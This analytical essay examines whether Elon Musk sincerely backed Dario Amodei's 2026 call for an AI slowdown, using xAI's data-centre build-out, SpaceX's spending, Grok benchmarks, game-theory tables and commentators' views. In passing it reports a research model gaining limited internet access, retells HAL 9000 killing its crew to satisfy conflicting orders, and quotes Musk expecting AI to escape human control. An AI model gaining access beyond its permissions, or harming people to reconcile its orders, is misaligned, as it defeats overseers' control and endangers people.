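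Connecting a site this size to the grid can take years, so xAI rented gas turbines to avoid the wait. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis found about 240 megawatts of rented turbines at the first Colossus site, and seven more turbines of 35 megawatts each running at a disused power plant. xAI's orders, about 1,140 megawatts, made up 67 per cent of its main supplier's order book. A joint venture in which xAI held just under half was to own most of that capacity, so xAI was also committing to gas power for the long term.

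Power is a better guide to growth than the number of chips, because a new chip can do several times the work of an H100. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, reported that its computing capacity had reached 1.4 gigawatts by the second quarter of 2026, up from 0.4 gigawatts a year earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That is 3.5 times as much power, and because newer chips also do more per watt, the amount of computation must have grown even more.

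In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent capacity at both Colossus sites to Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Part of the growth in Memphis therefore speeds up the development of Claude instead of Grok, and the 1.4 gigawatt figure probably overstates by a good deal the capacity xAI has for its own models.

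Data centres are also slow to reflect a change in plans. One that opens in October 2026 would result from orders the company placed a year or more earlier, so its opening would be little evidence of what Musk thought of Amodei's essay in September. A cancelled order or an abandoned building site would be much stronger evidence, but no report describes either.

### The merger with SpaceX and the spending on AI

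xAI's finances are much easier to follow now because SpaceX has to publish accounts. xAI's *Latest news* page dates the announcement of SpaceX's acquisition of the company to 2 February 2026. According to the reference site AgentWiki, SpaceX paid in shares, valuing xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX sold its own shares to the public in June. It called the AI business SpaceXAI until October, when Musk renamed it SpaceXSI. *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026) reported that President Trump had asked for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence".

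xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, after losing $1.56 billion the year before. The technology news site TechCrunch took these figures from the prospectus, and daily.dev summarises its article. SpaceX's capital spending on AI, which means spending on buildings and equipment and not on wages or electricity, came to $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it was nearly $16 billion, according to Fortune (2026), out of $18.4 billion for the whole company. Analysts had expected a total of $13.2 billion.

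Investors disliked this. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, told the magazine that the shares were falling because AI spending was more than double the forecasts. By 5 August they had fallen by about half from their June peak, and Fortune (2026) reported worries that Musk had oversold Grok. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, still said to expect similar capital spending in each of the next two quarters, and Musk defended the outlay. Weeks before Amodei offered a safety reason to build more slowly, Musk therefore had a financial one and did not act on it. Johnsen's forecast runs to the end of December, so it covers the whole period since the essay, and there is no sign that SpaceX has lowered it.

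Revenue also grew quickly, but much of it came from renting out computing power rather than from Grok. In the second quarter the AI business took in $2.56 billion, including $1.6 billion from computing leases, and made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. In the third quarter AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion and overtook that of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the growth to computing leases, Grok, the purchase of Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. At the full monthly price, Anthropic's contract alone is worth $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the third-quarter total.

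Anysphere makes Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code with AI. SpaceX exercised an option to buy Anysphere for $60 billion shortly after selling its shares. The two companies were already working together, since xAI trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026). SpaceX expected to complete the purchase in the third quarter, and by 21 September Deutscher counted Cursor among its recent acquisitions.

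The purchase matters for pace because AI companies rely on coding more than any other skill when they use models to build better ones, a process Amodei wanted them to treat with great care. The owner of a popular coding tool can also see which of a model's suggestions programmers keep and which they reject, which is useful training data. It is unclear how much of this data xAI has used, and on what terms with Cursor's customers. The $60 billion price strongly suggests that the buyer does not plan to fall behind in coding models.

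### Grok's distance from the leading models

Grok has nearly matched the leading models before, then fallen behind. According to AgentWiki, Grok-2 did about as well as the leading models of August 2024 on a ranking based on users' votes. In July 2025 xAI claimed top benchmark scores for Grok 4, but a year later the company was catching up again.

The best independent evidence from the summer of 2026 concerns Grok 4.6, which SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) covered on the day of its release. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and combines the results into a single index, scored Grok 4.6 about level with the strongest setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals* reports that Cognition, which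 makes AI coding agents, thought Grok 4.6 was better than GPT-5.6 Sol but slightly behind two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Cognition competes with Cursor, so it had no obvious reason to overpraise a model from Cursor's new owner.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks before Grok 4.6. By Cognition's judgement, which is only one firm's opinion, xAI was therefore a little more than two months behind the best model that Anthropic sold to the public. That is a small gap for a company that started years after its rivals.

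xAI was further behind if one counts the leaders' unreleased models. Axios noted that these were more capable than the released ones, and that the companies considered some of them too sensitive for the public. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model for that reason in April. John Belton, a portfolio manager, told Axios, "I wouldn't say they've caught up to OpenAI or Anthropic." xAI may also have had stronger unreleased models, but outsiders could not compare them.

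Musk seems to have shared Belton's view in private. In August, Grace Kay of The Information reported on his first address to Cursor's staff under the headline "Grok Is Falling Behind". The wording is the headline's, and it doesn't make clear whether he meant coding, which is Cursor's business, or Grok's abilities in general. A new owner may also exaggerate a problem to motivate staff. At about the same time, Musk was publicly promising that Grok 4.7 would surpass the existing models, but an admission of weakness to employees is usually more credible than a public boast.

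Grok 4.7 only partly fulfilled that promise, even on the comparisons that SpaceX chose. Deutscher reports that it easily beat Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design, but scored below OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra on chip design. SpaceX also reported that coding tasks cost less to complete with Grok 4.7 than with Fable 5.1 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at an average of $4.69 each. That comparison used CursorBench, which a SpaceX subsidiary had developed, and SpaceX ran the rival models in versions designed for quality over economy. A week earlier, Musk had told an audience that companies should not evaluate their own work.

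These September results are weaker evidence than the August ones, because developers pick tests that suit their models. They are consistent with Grok being competitive in some kinds of work and behind OpenAI in others. The leading developers also kept releasing models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, which Artificial Analysis ranked first.

The gap between xAI and its rivals depends on how fast all of them are developing their models, so it cannot show by itself whether xAI has slowed down. If all the companies slowed equally, the gap would stay the same. It does show that xAI stood to gain if its rivals slowed down, and to lose a good deal if it slowed down alone.

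### Memphis and Terafab at the All-In Summit

Musk explained his post to the All-In Summit by video link from Memphis. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, was on stage in Los Angeles and told the hosts that Musk ought to spend more time in Memphis. One host replied that Musk was there now and needed to be, to get the GPUs installed. In 李's Chinese transcript, Musk then calls his Airstream trailer in Memphis his "palace". The host told the audience that Musk was also helping to put up the building, and that he was the kind of boss who sleeps on the factory floor.

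Within days of endorsing an essay about slowing down, Musk was on site adding computing power. The evidence for this is a host's praise during friendly banter, which is weaker than a construction report, but nobody on stage disputed it and it fits with the spending that Johnsen had forecast in August.

A host also said that developers had never really designed their models so that people could see what they were doing, and asked whether the industry had gone too fast. Musk replied that the problem was companies grading their own work, then argued for testing by competitors. He doesn't say in the transcript 李 printed whether the industry had gone too fast, but the transcript is abridged, so he may have said more about it.

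The conversation then turned to Terafab, a chip factory that SpaceX and Tesla, Musk's car company, are planning together. Musk said his companies would be in serious trouble if they could not get chips and had no other source. He also said that the world's chip factories were already running at close to full capacity and would not be able to make enough for the data centres, cars and humanoid robots he has in mind. Terafab would need to cover processors, memory and packaging, the stage in which a manufacturer assembles finished chips into working parts. Musk thought his companies had to either build it or give up on further growth.

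Terafab will not affect any Grok model soon. The companies were starting with a research plant at Tesla's site in Austin, Texas, and had ordered the equipment. Musk thought it might make something useful by the end of 2027, though not in large quantities. Part of the output would go into cars and robots, so the factory is only partly a bet on frontier models. Still, in planning for the years ahead, Musk described a shortage of chips as an obstacle and was spending money to remove it, whereas someone who expected or wanted the industry to hold back might have welcomed the shortage.

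### The three companies after 12 September

OpenAI was the first of the three to pause any work. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Frontier training resumed without live internet access, and the company now has a central system that can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

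In Amodei's terms this was a pause, because OpenAI stopped when something went wrong, fixed the immediate problem and resumed. Its handling of new releases looks more like the pacing he had in mind. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but it has not said by how much.

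Anthropic took longer to act on its own chief executive's essay. It kept releasing models in the autumn, including Fable 5.2 and the matching version of Mythos, and Amodei did not announce the delay of at least six weeks to its next pretraining run until 30 November. Smaller experiments continue during the delay. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

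Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group Lifland writes for, estimated that the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. Most of the delay could disappear because researchers waiting for a big training run can spend the time improving the method, so the run goes better when it starts. Other companies don't wait, and one of them may reach the dangerous capability first. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions. The forecasters favour a far more drastic slowdown than Amodei does, so they have no interest in overstating the effect of his measures. But even if their estimate is too low by a factor of five, the effect is about two weeks.

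xAI's record over the same weeks contains no comparable decision. On 18 September the company released a speech model, Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0, and three days later Grok 4.7. Musk signed the White House accord at the end of the month, which placed no limit on training. In October the AI business got its new name and reported its tripled revenue. There is no report that xAI postponed a training run, withheld a finished model, cancelled an order for chips or gave up a building after Amodei's essay appeared.

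The release of Grok 4.7 is the nearest thing to a delay. At the beginning of September, Musk announced that the model would be out in ten days, which The Standard worked out to be around 12 September, the day Amodei published. It came out nine days after that. xAI had added new safeguards, and said the model had set records on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity. If xAI held Grok 4.7 back to finish that work, it slowed down very slightly for safety. But it does not seem to have given a reason, and Musk misses his own deadlines so often that a nine-day delay needs little explanation.

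xAI released three main models in the 75 days up to 21 September and is not known to have released another in the 75 days after. This gap does not show that Musk took Amodei's advice, because three models in one summer is a short record to measure against, and xAI had gone months without a major release before. The company was also supposed to be finishing Grok 5, a much larger model that would tie up chips and staff, so a long gap would be expected even if it were working at full speed.

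Outsiders would not necessarily know if xAI had slowed down. Anthropic delayed a training run that had no public date, and people learned of it only because Amodei announced it. xAI could have made the same decision without announcing it, perhaps to avoid alarming investors who already doubted Grok. But it would also have had some reason to announce a voluntary delay, which would have been an easy way to answer critics of its safety record. The timing of Grok 5 probably won't show whether xAI slowed down. Musk has promised the model by the end of December, and if it is late again, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether xAI was being cautious or had ordinary development problems.

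## Can Musk support a slowdown while xAI keeps building?

Musk can in principle do both, because a company may want every developer to slow down and still build as fast as possible until the others agree. xAI's expansion therefore does not by itself show that he was insincere when he posted "Dario is right". But this defence works only for someone who also tries to bring about an agreement, and Musk seldom uses it. He usually says that nobody can stop AI and that he would rather help build it than watch.

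### Racing until there is an agreement

Suppose companies A and B must each decide whether to slow down or race. The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, taking both profit and safety into account.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

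If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A's chief executive could sincerely campaign for a slowdown and still order more chips.

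An enforceable agreement changes each company's incentives. If a regulator takes 2 points from any company that races, racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and racing together is worth −1 instead of 1. Each company then does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. Any penalty greater than 1 point has this effect.

Companies that face the same choice repeatedly might manage without a regulator. A company that breaks an agreement gains one point in the first round, when it gets 4 instead of 3. Its rival then stops cooperating, and the company loses two points in every later round. That prospect deters a company that cares about the future, but only if its rival can detect the breach. From outside, a company can rarely tell whether a competitor is slowing down, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability."

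Anthropic has used a similar argument to explain why it would not stop alone. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, repeats the company's remark that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Amodei asked for coordination in September while Anthropic kept releasing models. Anyone who accepts his reason for continuing must also accept it from Musk.

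In these numbers, a company gets 0 for slowing down alone, as if its restraint would make nobody safer. But a second company in the race might add considerably to the danger. If so, racing each other could be worth −1 to each company, and a company facing a determined rival would do better to slow down and get 0. This matters for Musk, who used to put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Someone who believes that needs a reason to think that his own company adds little to the risk, or reduces it.

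Someone who sincerely supports a coordinated slowdown should also be willing to take easy steps that make one more likely. Musk could let outsiders check xAI, so that rivals have reason to trust it. He could ask governments for rules that bind everyone. The easiest step would be to promise to slow down if his main competitors did, since he would give up nothing if they refused.

Musk has accepted some checks on xAI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that xAI was among the companies that signed the White House accord in September, and xAI lets a US government centre test its models. In his November essay, Amodei said the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, which is a generous description of its terms. But the accord is voluntary, and xAI has not opened itself to the kind of evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit.

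There is much less evidence that Musk has worked for an agreement on the speed of AI development. He wants the United States and China to agree on peer review, which concerns testing. He has made no known promise to slow xAI down if others do the same. Amodei's November essay outlined a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but Musk had made no widely reported response by early December.

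One allegation would count heavily against Musk if it were true. *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the slowdown debate by 浩然, says that in May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order requiring a 90-day government safety review of frontier models. In this account, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called to warn that it would slow American companies down. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives then called too, and Trump dropped the order at the last minute. 浩然 gives no source for the calls. Musk could have objected honestly to this review, because he doubts that officials can judge a frontier model. But a 90-day wait for every company is close to what he asked the US governors for in 2017, and someone looking for a way out of the race would have had reason to welcome it.

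### Musk's reasons for building AI

In an episode of the podcast *The Builders* broadcast on 20 October 2026, Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson observed that Musk had gone from calling for a worldwide pause to training his own models with enormous computing power, and asked how he now judged the threat. 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) gives the exchange in Chinese. Musk answered that AI might still threaten human existence and that he had never denied it, but that no individual could call off a global race. Once he understood this, he said, he could either watch or join in. He found joining in more meaningful, and thought it might give him some practical means of correcting the technology's course.

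Musk had described the same choice between participant and spectator in June 2025, so he did not invent it to explain his September post. It also follows from his statement, on the day he launched xAI in July 2023, that he would pause advanced AI if he could but thought this was unrealistic.

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Musk explained what he hopes to achieve by taking part in AI development. Mowshowitz quotes much of the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk imagined a world with a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence, and thought it "foolish to assume" that people could stay in charge of it. He said people could still give AI the right values, then immediately corrected this to "try to have the right values". He wanted to ensure that humans would at least be "along for the ride".

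Musk wants AI to value truthfulness and curiosity. He reasons that an AI trying to understand the universe must not deceive itself, and that it would let humanity survive because it would find people more interesting than rocks and want to see what becomes of them. He told Isaacson that forcing a model to accept two contradictory statements as true could drive it mad. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to take a crew to their destination and to hide the mission's purpose from them, and tries to satisfy both orders by killing the crew and delivering their bodies.

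If AI will escape human control no matter who builds it, and the developer's choice of values decides how it treats people, then a person who trusts his own choice more than his competitors' has a reason to build it. This argument differs from the prisoner's dilemma and fits less well with a slowdown. A company racing only because its rivals race would be glad to stop once they agreed to, but one that wants to give the most powerful AI its values has to be near the front, and an agreement that fixed it in third place would prevent that.

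Mowshowitz finds the part about curiosity especially weak. Even if people are more interesting than rocks, an AI might be able to create something more interesting than people with the same energy and materials. Musk suggests that robots would be dull because they are all alike, but Mowshowitz replies that an AI that valued variety could make them different. A curious AI might also find people most interesting under conditions they would hate. These objections are serious because Musk's plan depends on a curious AI leaving humanity in reasonable peace, and he has compared only a few of the things such an AI might do.

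Other critics dispute the claim that nobody can stop. The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, answered that people can still call for an international ban on superintelligence. He granted that a ban was not the most likely outcome, but said people could make it more likely by writing to their representatives and arguing for it in the press. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", Karpf writes, because regulation changes what companies can profit from.

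Musk is surely right that he could not end the race alone. If xAI closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers would continue. Companies and governments might still be able to slow it together, the possibility Amodei raised. Musk is better placed than almost anyone to improve the odds, since he owns a large social network and a frontier AI company, and he sat with the president at the White House two weeks after the essay appeared. Whether his prediction that nobody will slow down comes true depends partly on what he does.

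He also has positive reasons for wanting AI. In July 2026 he told The Economist that it would bring an age in which "anyone can have anything they think of" (quoted in Novak, 2026, *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*). In October, according to 虎嗅网's summary, he told Isaacson that interest on the American federal debt now exceeds the defence budget, and that politicians cannot cut spending enough because a powerful group defends every wasteful item. He concluded that only AI and robots could raise productivity fast enough to solve the problem. For someone who believes this, even a slowdown that every company joined would have a serious downside.

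He also told Patel that China would otherwise win, and said SpaceX planned to go public because he was solving for speed, which required capital. Mowshowitz paraphrases both remarks, which date from seven months before "Dario is right". They are consistent with believing that AI is dangerous, but one would not expect them from someone waiting for permission to slow down.

### Whether a slowdown helps a company that is behind

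Musk's critics often say that a slowdown would suit him because xAI is trying to catch up, a view 浩然 took on 17 September. Three days later, 이병철's *세계 최강 AI 기업이 주장하는 AI 감속론, 진정성 의문* (2026), a report from New York in the Korean newspaper Financial News, presented nearly the opposite suspicion. Its headline questions the sincerity of the world's strongest AI companies in calling for a slowdown. The report describes objections from companies behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which say that safety is a pretext and that rules made in its name would lock in the three leaders' dominance.

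Both suspicions can be reasonable because they concern different kinds of slowdown. Suppose all the companies normally move at the same speed and xAI is six months behind the leaders, meaning it would need six months at that speed to build what they have today. The table shows each company's position in months of normal progress, starting from where xAI is now.

| Months from now | Leaders at half speed | xAI at full speed | xAI at half speed |
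|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 6 |

If only the leaders slow down, xAI gains half a month on them every month and catches up after twelve. If everyone slows down, the gap in capability stays the same over the year, but xAI falls further behind in time, because at half speed it would need a year to reach the leaders' current level. A slowdown would therefore help xAI if it applied only to the leaders, while a general one would protect them, as the Korean critics feared.

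How much a slowdown would help xAI depends on how much the leaders slow down. The time xAI needs to catch up is the gap divided by the share of their speed that the leaders give up. If they give up only a tenth, xAI would need five years to close a six-month gap. If the gap is closer to two months, as one firm's comparison of public models suggested in August, xAI would close it in four months with the leaders at half speed.

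These calculations assume a steady pace of progress, which Amodei thinks is ending. If better models help build their successors, the leaders will extend their lead each month, and a company in xAI's position has more to lose if nothing changes. A speed limit on using AI to build AI would then help xAI a little, even if xAI had to obey it, because it would slow the companies with the best models most. This is the strongest argument for 浩然's suspicion, though it does not appear in the commentary.

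Amodei's second step resembles the general slowdown. It would cover frontier companies in all democratic countries, including xAI, and he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the limit applied to each company's rate of progress, xAI would keep its rank among them. A limit on all models above some level of capability would be better for xAI, because the leaders would have to stop at that level while xAI caught up.

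The same agreement would not cover Chinese developers, so it would slow only the leaders, and xAI would be among the companies losing ground to them. Trump cited this danger when he rejected the idea. It gives Musk a commercial reason to dislike Amodei's second step unless the third, an agreement with China, comes with it.

Events in the autumn were closer to the case that favours xAI, because OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work and xAI announced no delay. But the advantage was small, since a six-week delay at Anthropic would close less than a quarter of a six-month gap, even if its researchers learned nothing useful in the meantime and no other company was ahead.

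Musk's plan for mutual testing would hardly change the gap, because Grok would wait as long as Claude before each release and training would continue as before. 浩然 nevertheless suspects that Musk wants to use the plan to hold back the leaders and write the industry's rules himself, while keeping the government out. Musk does want officials to act only as a last resort, which gives some support to the claim about government. The claim about delay is harder to accept because, although rivals might raise more alarms about the most capable models, they would also get to examine Grok, which has one of the worse safety records in the group. xAI's most likely gain would be an early look at its competitors' products.

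A company's place in the AI race is also a poor predictor of what its chief executive will say about slowing down. Meta was behind too, yet 이병철 reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had recently told Trump they were worried about a new AI regulator. If Zuckerberg had supported the regulator, critics could just as easily have said he wanted to slow the leaders.

### Sincere alarm and commercial interest

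Commentators have offered at least four explanations of the post. Musk may have been truly alarmed, he may have been serving his business, he may have said something agreeable because it required nothing of him, or he may have been careful not to anger the White House. More than one could be true. Outsiders cannot observe his motives, but each explanation implies different conduct.

Mowshowitz thinks Musk's fear of AI is real but his thinking about it is confused. He calls Musk an unreliable narrator who often says things that are plainly false, and worries that Musk deals with the danger in ways that justify his actions and let him sleep at night. On this account, Musk is persuading himself that building AI is the responsible choice, not trying to deceive others.

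Musk has expressed alarm about AI for years, including when it was inconvenient, as one would expect if the alarm is sincere. His public warnings go back to 2014, long before he had his own AI company. He repeated the warning to Isaacson in October 2026, when he was selling Grok to customers and SpaceX to investors, and the president was calling such fears a hoax.

One would also expect an owner alarmed about AI to take unusual care over safety at his own company, but Musk's record there is poor. Mowshowitz reports that xAI's safety team had left by February 2026. Musk responded that safety teams have no power and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". His low opinion of such teams is at least consistent with his view that companies cannot judge themselves. But xAI had lost its safety team, and rivals had not agreed to test Grok in its place.

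浩然 attributes the whole September debate to self-interest, writing that Amodei was preparing to sell Anthropic's shares and wanted to raise their price by stressing safety. Altman's company had lost $38.5 billion in 2025 and needed a respectable reason to delay its own listing. In this account, Huang opposed a slowdown because he sells the chips, and Trump opposed it because voters blamed data centres for their electricity bills. 浩然 also writes that xAI had just finished pretraining Grok 4.8 and was starting its reinforcement learning when Musk endorsed Amodei.

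The commentary goes too far in concluding that the debate had nothing to do with humanity's fate. 浩然 argues that if AI could end humanity within decades, debate could not prevent it, and that if debate can prevent it, it was never a doomsday threat. But governments argued about nuclear tests for years before they agreed to limit them, and that doesn't show the bombs were harmless. Someone with something to gain may also be right. Amodei would have the same reason to advertise Anthropic's caution whether or not the danger were real.

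The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gives a harsher account of Musk in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). Goertzel says that after the alarm of 2014 Musk turned to building artificial general intelligence himself and controlling as much of it as he could. It is hard to tell this apart from Musk's own explanation that he wants to guide AI to safety, since either motive would lead him to found a company and buy chips. The two motives should lead to different reactions when someone else could restrain him. Musk supported California's SB 1047, which would have given the state some power over xAI, but he has since moved towards arrangements in which nobody could overrule him.

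Musk's answer at the All-In Summit makes it seem unlikely that he endorsed Amodei to slow his rivals down. When the host asked which part of Amodei's essay he agreed with, Musk named the danger and then moved on to testing. Amodei and Altman had just said publicly that frontier companies should go slower. If Musk had hoped to profit from that, he could have praised their restraint and urged them to begin at once.

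Musk's commercial interests also conflict. Anthropic is a large customer for SpaceX's computing power and can leave at short notice. A long slowdown at Anthropic might help Grok catch up, but it could also reduce Anthropic's need for Musk's chips. Commercial interest is consistent with the building, the spending and the release of Grok 4.7 nine days after the post. It explains the post less well, because xAI had little to gain from three words that Musk narrowed within two days.

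Mowshowitz raises another problem with a purely commercial explanation. Musk expects people to lose control of the world to AI, and Mowshowitz asks what use SpaceX stock would be to him then. Beddoes pressed Musk on a similar point in July, asking how his companies would continue to exist, and Novak thought Musk's answers did not stand up to scrutiny. Musk may not fully believe his forecast, or he may believe it and still want to win in the years before it comes true.

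### A costless statement and caution towards the White House

"It costs nothing to say", the Substack writer Grech writes of Musk's post in an essay titled "Dario is right". He contrasts Musk with Amodei. In February Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract that would have allowed its models to be used for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Trump banned it from federal systems. In June the Commerce Department stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Grech sees these measures as the consequences of acting on a belief that the government dislikes.

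Musk's post came with no promise, and xAI did not change afterwards. Both facts fit the explanation that the post was only an easy gesture better than they fit any other. But people often say true things without giving anything up, so these facts help in judging how much weight to put on the post but are very little evidence of whether Musk believed it. The post also had some downside for Musk. In February he was publicly attacking Anthropic and suggesting that its name would turn out to mean the opposite, "misanthropic", but in September he told his followers that the head of the company, a direct competitor about to sell its shares, was right.

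Grech also accuses Musk and Altman of going quiet once Trump had attacked the idea. He calls this cowardice and thinks what matters is whose displeasure each man was willing to risk. He says he is not judging anyone's inner life and that nobody needs to know whether the cause was fear or ambition.

The All-In interview disproves the part of this claim about the danger. Musk affirmed the danger the day after Trump first dismissed the essay, and SmokingJoe's summary of the video was online more than two days before Grech published. It isn't clear whether Musk spoke before or after Trump's phone call to Huang at the same conference.

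Grech also wrote that all three men had claimed to support the commitment to embedded evaluators, but only Amodei and Altman had done so. Musk had not clearly taken the position that Grech accused him of abandoning.

Musk avoided contradicting Trump directly, signed what Trump put in front of him and asked for nothing that might slow American companies, as someone anxious to stay on good terms with the White House would. When Musk signed the accord, Trump also backed more data centres, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*. In October Musk renamed his AI business to match the president's preferred term. He had plenty to lose from a quarrel, since SpaceX depends on government contracts and Anthropic's treatment had shown the damage one could do.

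Fear of the president may have affected how forcefully Musk spoke in September, but it is not needed to explain why he did not ask for a slowdown. He had reached his position on slowing down before Trump attacked Amodei's essay. His doubts about a stop button and his proposal for mutual testing both date from July.
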